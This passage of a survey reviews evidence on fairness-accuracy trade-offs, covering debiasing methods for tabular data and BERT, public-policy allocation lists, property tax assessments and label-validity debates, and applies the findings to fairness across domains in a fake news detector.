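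The table shows average changes relative to ordinary training, in percentage points. Feature mixing adds artificial records made by blending the records of people with the same label from different states and years. Group mixing does the same across demographic groups. Balanced accuracy gives the positive and negative classes equal weight. The last column shows the share of cases in which overall performance was acceptable but harm to a subgroup increased.

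| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Hidden subgroup harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature mixing | +0.16 | −0.05 | +0.10 | 30.7% |
| Reweighting | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.13 | 1.4% |
| Group mixing | −1.03 | −0.34 | −1.13 | 3.1% |
| Threshold adjustment | −13.27 | −5.73 | −13.26 | 1.0% |

Feature mixing had the best average accuracy but by far the most hidden harm. Threshold adjustment had the least hidden harm, probably because its overall accuracy was seldom acceptable.

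Part of the 13-point loss arises because Tomar chose thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, while the other methods were optimized for ordinary accuracy. The average also includes runs with missing labels. Cruz and Hardt, who had better results on similar census data, chose thresholds for ordinary accuracy and allowed a small gap between groups.

The threshold results show levelling down on tabular data. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points for both the whole population and the worst-served combination of race and sex. Balanced accuracy fell less for the worst-served combination (3.2 points) than for the whole population (5.7 points).

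Tomar also found that in 69.9% of cases where a method narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one point, the gap between combinations of race and sex widened or the worst-served combination lost accuracy. The figure was 55.0% when Tomar only repeated ordinary training with another random seed, and 94.2% for threshold adjustment. Among the few threshold results that an auditor might accept, with accuracy within one point of ordinary training, it was 61.7%, which is close enough to 55.0% that the difference could be chance.

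Reducing bias on one attribute can also increase it on another. When Xiao and colleagues used Fair-SMOTE to reduce bias on one attribute, such as sex, the demographic parity gap for the other attribute, such as race, grew by 97% on average. With Correlation Tuning, that gap changed by less than 1%. Similarly, evening out a fake news detector's errors across subjects could make them less even across sources.

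### Eight methods on a language model

Large comparisons are rarer for text. In *FairLangProc*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) applied eight debiasing methods to BERT and tested the resulting models on GLUE, a set of nine English tasks such as judging grammar, sentiment and whether two questions mean the same thing. Without debiasing, the average score was 77.4. Two methods raised it, to at most 78.8, and six lowered it, to as little as 74.6.

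Two tasks largely determine this ranking. One is WNLI, a pronoun task whose scores are consistent with a test set of only 71 items. The top-ranked method, which encourages the network to spread its attention over more words, answered 11 more of these items correctly than ordinary BERT. The other task is rating how similar two sentences are, where two methods' scores fell from 88 to about 55 and 60. On the remaining seven tasks, ordinary BERT averages 80.5 and the top-ranked method averages 80.3.

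To measure bias, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues compared how closely BERT associates words about mathematics and art with male and female terms. A positive score means mathematics is closer to the male terms, and a negative score means the reverse. Averaging the scores lets opposite biases cancel out. The attention method's low average of 0.049, compared with 0.244 for ordinary BERT, includes a strong reverse association of −0.762 on one task. The table uses absolute values and leaves the two unstable tasks out of the performance average.

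| Training | Average performance, seven tasks | Average size of gender association |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 | 0.244 |
| Swapping gendered words in the training text | 80.8 | 0.151 |
| Spreading attention | 80.3 | 0.247 |
| BLIND, a reweighting method | 78.5 | 0.092 |
| Updating only part of the network | 78.0 | 0.086 |

By this calculation, the attention method did not reduce the association. The two methods that reduced it most also lowered performance by 2 to 2.5 points, while swapping gendered words reduced the association by more than a third without lowering performance. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept without repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths mean little. The association score measures how BERT represents words, not whether it makes more mistakes for one group, which is the kind of bias that matters for a multi-domain detector.

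## What records from public-sector systems show

Most large comparisons use benchmark datasets, where nobody acts on the predictions. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, used records from programmes that must decide whom to help. They found that evening out the results between groups reduced accuracy very little.

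### Choosing a fixed number of people to help

Three of the four cases came from work with government agencies. The fourth uses public data from DonorsChoose, a charity that helps teachers raise money for classroom supplies, and is based on a hypothetical programme that would support requests at risk of failing.

| Setting | What the model predicts | Places on the list | Label rate | Groups compared |
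|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | 500 | 12% | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Safety violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Poorer and richer neighbourhoods |
| School dropout, El Salvador | Student does not return next year | 10,000 | 25% | Students well over the usual age for their grade, and others |
| Classroom fundraising | Request misses its goal within four months | 1,000 | 24% | Poorer and less poor schools |

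Each programme has a fixed number of places, k, so Rodolfa and colleagues measure accuracy as precision, the share of people on the list who turn out to need help. They measure fairness as the ratio between two groups' recall, where recall is the share of a group's people in need who are on the list. Before any correction, recall disparities ranged from 50% to 250%.

The correction gives each group its own cut-off but keeps the total at k:

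1. Rank the people in each group by their score, using records from an earlier period.
2. For each person, calculate the group's recall if the list stopped there.
3. Merge the groups in order of this recall, lowest first, and take the first k people.
4. Count each group's places, and fill them with its highest-scoring people in the next period.

Correcting the lists changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any setting, and the changes were not statistically significant. Each setting had only five to ten test periods, so the significance tests could have missed a small loss. On the El Salvador list, one percentage point would be 100 students.

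The result depends on the correction method. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) tested other methods on the same four problems. Resampling the training data helped in only some settings. A fairness constraint during training barely helped in three settings and made the fourth worse, probably because it equalized error rates at the model's ordinary cut-off rather than at the much higher one needed for a short list. Choosing the fairest of many trained models removed the disparity in the fundraising data but reduced precision by nearly half. Only methods with separate cut-offs for each group worked consistently, and they lost no appreciable accuracy.

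Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, also found that fairness depended heavily on the selection rule. They predicted long-term unemployment from German administrative records and compared different policies for classifying jobseekers.

### Why a fixed list makes the correction cheap

Suppose fact-checkers can review 100 posts a day. A detector's list contains 70 Disaster posts and 30 Finance posts, and 80% of each are fake. If each domain has 200 fakes that day, recall is 28% in Disaster and 12% in Finance. The team replaces the 20 lowest-scoring Disaster posts with the next 20 Finance posts. If 16 of the removed posts and 15 of the added ones are fake, recall becomes 20% in Disaster and 19.5% in Finance, while precision falls only from 80% to 79%.

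In general,

loss of precision = (places moved ÷ k) × (share of fakes among removed posts − share among added posts).

Here a fifth of the places move and the shares differ by five points, so the loss is one point. The gap was much wider in the earlier example with one threshold for two domains, where about 65% of the Disaster posts the detector stopped flagging were fake, compared with 38% of the Finance posts it started flagging. That correction also had to equalize false alarms, whereas this one equalizes only recall.

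Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that precision is similar with and without the correction when far more people need help than the programme can reach. In El Salvador, the list had 10,000 places for about 300,000 students, of whom roughly 75,000 would leave school. Many students just below the cut-off were therefore about as likely to leave as those just above it. They expect larger losses of precision on longer lists, or where the model predicts much better for one group than for another. They did not test this explanation directly. When they varied the list length in the Kansas data, the correction made essentially no difference to precision at any length they tried.

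Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, agree only in part. They measured the loss of precision on six datasets, for lists covering between 1% and 100% of the population. Averaged over all list lengths, requiring equal recall lowered precision by at most 1.4 points, and requiring demographic parity lowered it by at most 6.9. But in four datasets the loss was greatest on short lists. They found the loss negligible on very short lists only when the label rate was much higher than the share of people selected and the model was good enough. The programmes in El Salvador and San Jose clearly met the condition on label rates.

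The loss from changing who is on a short list would look even smaller if measured by overall accuracy. Replacing one person can create at most two errors, one for the person removed and one for the person added, although Goethals and colleagues' bound allows for only one. If the list covers 1% of the population, replacing everyone on it lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points, even if precision falls from 100% to zero.

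*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) shows theoretically that when resources are limited, the loss from some fairness definitions has no upper bound. The paper proposes a form of proportional fairness and a variant of equal recall for which the loss is bounded.

### From two or three groups to nine domains

The public-policy results apply most directly to a detector that chooses posts for fact-checkers to review, where a false alarm wastes a checker's time. If the platform instead labels or removes posts automatically, a false alarm mislabels or removes a true report, and equalizing recall across domains does not equalize false alarms. The platform also need not flag a fixed number of posts, so the reason for the small loss of accuracy may no longer hold.

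Small domains can also be a difficulty. In the Kansas data, Rodolfa and colleagues also compared white, Black and Hispanic people. The correction brought recall for Black and white people close to equality, but results for Hispanic people, about 11% of each cohort, varied more over time. Those results varied most when each group had its own model, probably because a model chosen on few cases looks better than it is. When the researchers resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20%, separate models became competitive with a single one.

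Six of Weibo21's nine domains each contain at most 11% of the posts. A fifth of the dataset has about 19 fake Science posts, so a list with 20% recall in Science would contain about four of them, and one more or one fewer would change recall by about five percentage points. The public-policy models also had administrative records of each person's group, whereas a news post may belong to several domains.

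### Property tax assessments

Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied 26 million US property sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 95% of counties, in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*. Counties tax a home in proportion to its assessed value, which should match its market price. An assessment that is too high shifts some of the tax burden onto that home's owner. If counties overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, the tax is regressive, because owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their home's value.

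Suppose a county assesses a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $360,000. The errors are 20% and 10%, so the mean absolute percentage error, the study's main accuracy measure, is 15%. At a tax rate of 1%, the first owner pays 1.2% of the home's price and the second pays 0.9%.

Smith and colleagues measure regressivity in three ways:

- **Price-related differential:** the average ratio of assessed value to price, divided by total assessed value over total price. Here it is 1.05 ÷ 0.96 = 1.09, and values above 1.03 indicate regressivity.
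- **Log coefficient:** the slope of log(assessed value ÷ price) against log(price). Here it is −0.21, and negative values indicate regressivity.
- **Suits index:** a comparison of the cumulative shares of assessed value and price, starting with the cheapest homes. Negative values again indicate regressivity.

Assessments were regressive in 98% of counties, as measured by the log coefficient. Counties with more accurate assessments also had fairer ones, and this correlation was strong on all three measures. The correlation does not show that improving a county's accuracy would make its assessments fairer, because counties differ in other ways, such as house prices and the number of sales.

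To test the effect of better information, Smith and colleagues trained two models for each of 2,059 counties. One used three property characteristics, such as floor area and year of construction, and the other used up to twelve more. The extra information made a statistically significant difference to both accuracy and fairness in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. The finding that the two gains coincide more than 99% of the time is based on these 908 counties. In the other 1,151, at least one of the changes was not significant.

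The mathematics makes this agreement less surprising. It follows from Smith and colleagues' derivation that

change in log coefficient × variance of log prices = ½ × (change in variance of predictions + change in squared average error − change in mean squared error),

with predictions and errors also in logs. (Their printed result has a minus sign before the second term, but their own preceding step gives a plus.) They conclude that greater accuracy can go with either more or less fairness. However, suppose a model predicts the true average log price of homes with the same recorded features. Better features then raise the variance of its predictions by exactly as much as they lower its mean squared error, and the formula reduces to

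log coefficient = −(share of price variation that the model leaves unexplained).

In an idealized model, if the explained share rises from 60% to 70%, the coefficient moves from −0.4 to −0.3, so the gains in accuracy and fairness are two measures of the same improvement. Real models only approximate this ideal, and the main results use other measures, but the same mechanism applies. When a model has little information, its estimates for different homes are too close together, so it overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones.

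Appeals can make property assessments more accurate while making the property tax more regressive. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real overvaluations, but mostly on expensive homes.

### Adding Census data

Smith and colleagues next tested whether counties could improve on their current assessments. The baseline model predicted prices from those assessments and the date of sale. A second model added Census data on each neighbourhood, such as income, education and unemployment. The researchers used 1,619 counties and aimed to exclude states that cap increases in assessments.

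Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, about 14% of all the counties tested, and the other nine showed a trade-off. The nine include Queens County, although New York is on the study's list of excluded states. On average, assessments fell in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black. These neighbourhood averages do not show how individual Black homeowners would fare.

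Homes that sell may also differ from those that do not. Smith and colleagues reweighted the sales in ten counties to correct for this. Nine of the ten had improved on both measures before the reweighting, and six of those still showed significant improvements on both afterward.

Current assessments in these 229 counties were below the Pareto frontier, so better data could improve both accuracy and fairness. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) presents a general statistical test for whether an existing algorithm can be improved on both.

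Clearer evidence can make a classifier both more accurate and less biased across domains. In the earlier example with Disaster and Finance, it does both, lowering Total disparity from 0.52 to 0.06 even with the most accurate threshold in each domain. Once a detector has used all the available evidence, though, narrowing the remaining gap reduces accuracy.

Property assessment is a regression task, so the model predicts an amount and needs no cut-off between two classes. Fairness here also depends on price, which is the quantity the model predicts. In news classification, by contrast, the domain is separate from the label. A detector can become more accurate by relying on how common each label is in a domain, but this makes its errors less even across domains.

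*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) found that more flexible classifiers for US tax audits were more accurate but concentrated audits further on people with low to middle incomes. Changing the task from classification to predicting the amount of misreported tax shifted audits towards people with higher incomes and raised more revenue. But when the model also took full account of the cost of each audit, audits again fell almost entirely on people with lower incomes.

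### Whether recorded labels are the right yardstick

All these accuracy measurements treat the recorded outcome as correct, an assumption Cooper and Abrams (2021) dispute in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*. If lenders wrongly recorded reliable Black borrowers as likely defaulters, a model that correctly approves such borrowers is scored as less accurate. The accuracy score then partly measures agreement with past unfair decisions, and the supposed trade-off is between fairness and reproducing those decisions.

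They also object to describing the problem as an optimization between two competing goals, because this assumes a conflict and requires any accuracy lost to fairness to be justified. They want researchers to state such value judgements as openly as their mathematical assumptions. They do not consider collecting more data a neutral remedy, since it can mean more surveillance of groups that authorities already watch closely.

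Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, reply that if groups really differ in the outcome, an accurate model will reproduce the difference, and making the results more similar across groups requires errors. The conflict, in their view, therefore does not come from how researchers frame it. They accept that poor samples and models can exaggerate differences, but say the remedy is a more representative sample or a better model. They also criticize researchers who call any difference between groups "bias", a word that in statistics means a deviation from the true value. They argue that this usage hides a moral judgement and the loss of accuracy that comes from acting on it.

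The paper's argument is strongest for demographic parity, because Zhao and Gordon proved that a classifier satisfying it must make errors when label rates differ between groups. The paper's claim that accuracy and fairness can agree only if groups have equal outcomes is too broad, since a flawless detector satisfies equalized odds whatever the label rates. The paper's experiment adds little because it measures how much debiasing changes three artificial datasets, not how much accuracy a classifier loses.

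Neither paper shows how large the trade-off is in a given dataset. Cooper and Abrams show that wrong labels can make a loss of accuracy misleading, but not that the labels are wrong in any particular case. Poe and El Mestari assume that the labels are correct and the sample is representative, and their argument depends on both. The earlier argument for judging accuracy on an ideal distribution is similarly incomplete until someone shows that the ideal distribution describes the real cases.

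### Labels from moderators and fact-checkers

For fake news, the labels could be wrong and the checked posts could be unrepresentative. Suppose Weibo's moderators misjudged 30 of the 591 Disaster posts labelled fake in Weibo21. A detector that classified every post correctly would then score 96.1% in that domain and appear to miss 5% of the fakes. Training it to agree with the moderators would raise its score but make it misclassify more posts.

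Wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain the large differences between domains. About 378 of the 591 "fake" labels in Disaster would have to be wrong to bring the share of posts labelled fake down to that of Finance. A more likely cause is how fact-checkers choose posts. They cannot check every post, and they may prefer claims that spread widely, could cause harm or are easy to verify. If they mostly pick suspicious disaster stories, the share labelled fake can be far higher than the true share among all disaster posts, even if every label is correct.

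This selection weakens Poe and El Mestari's case on Weibo21, because their argument requires a representative sample and the dataset is not one. As the earlier single-threshold example showed, the accuracy lost to debiasing depends on the mix of posts in the test set. But their warning about test sets that researchers have adjusted to make groups similar also applies here. A balanced test set is no more likely to match the platform just because debiasing appears to lose no accuracy on it.

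Selection may also hide part of the trade-off. If checkers avoid claims they cannot verify, the dataset contains fewer ambiguous posts than the platform, and a detector relies most on the label rate when a post is ambiguous.

Checking a random sample of a platform's posts would give better estimates of the label rates, but it would take a lot of work. If 2% of posts were fake, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 200 fakes, or about 22 per domain if they were spread evenly over nine domains. With 22 fakes, a measured false negative rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.
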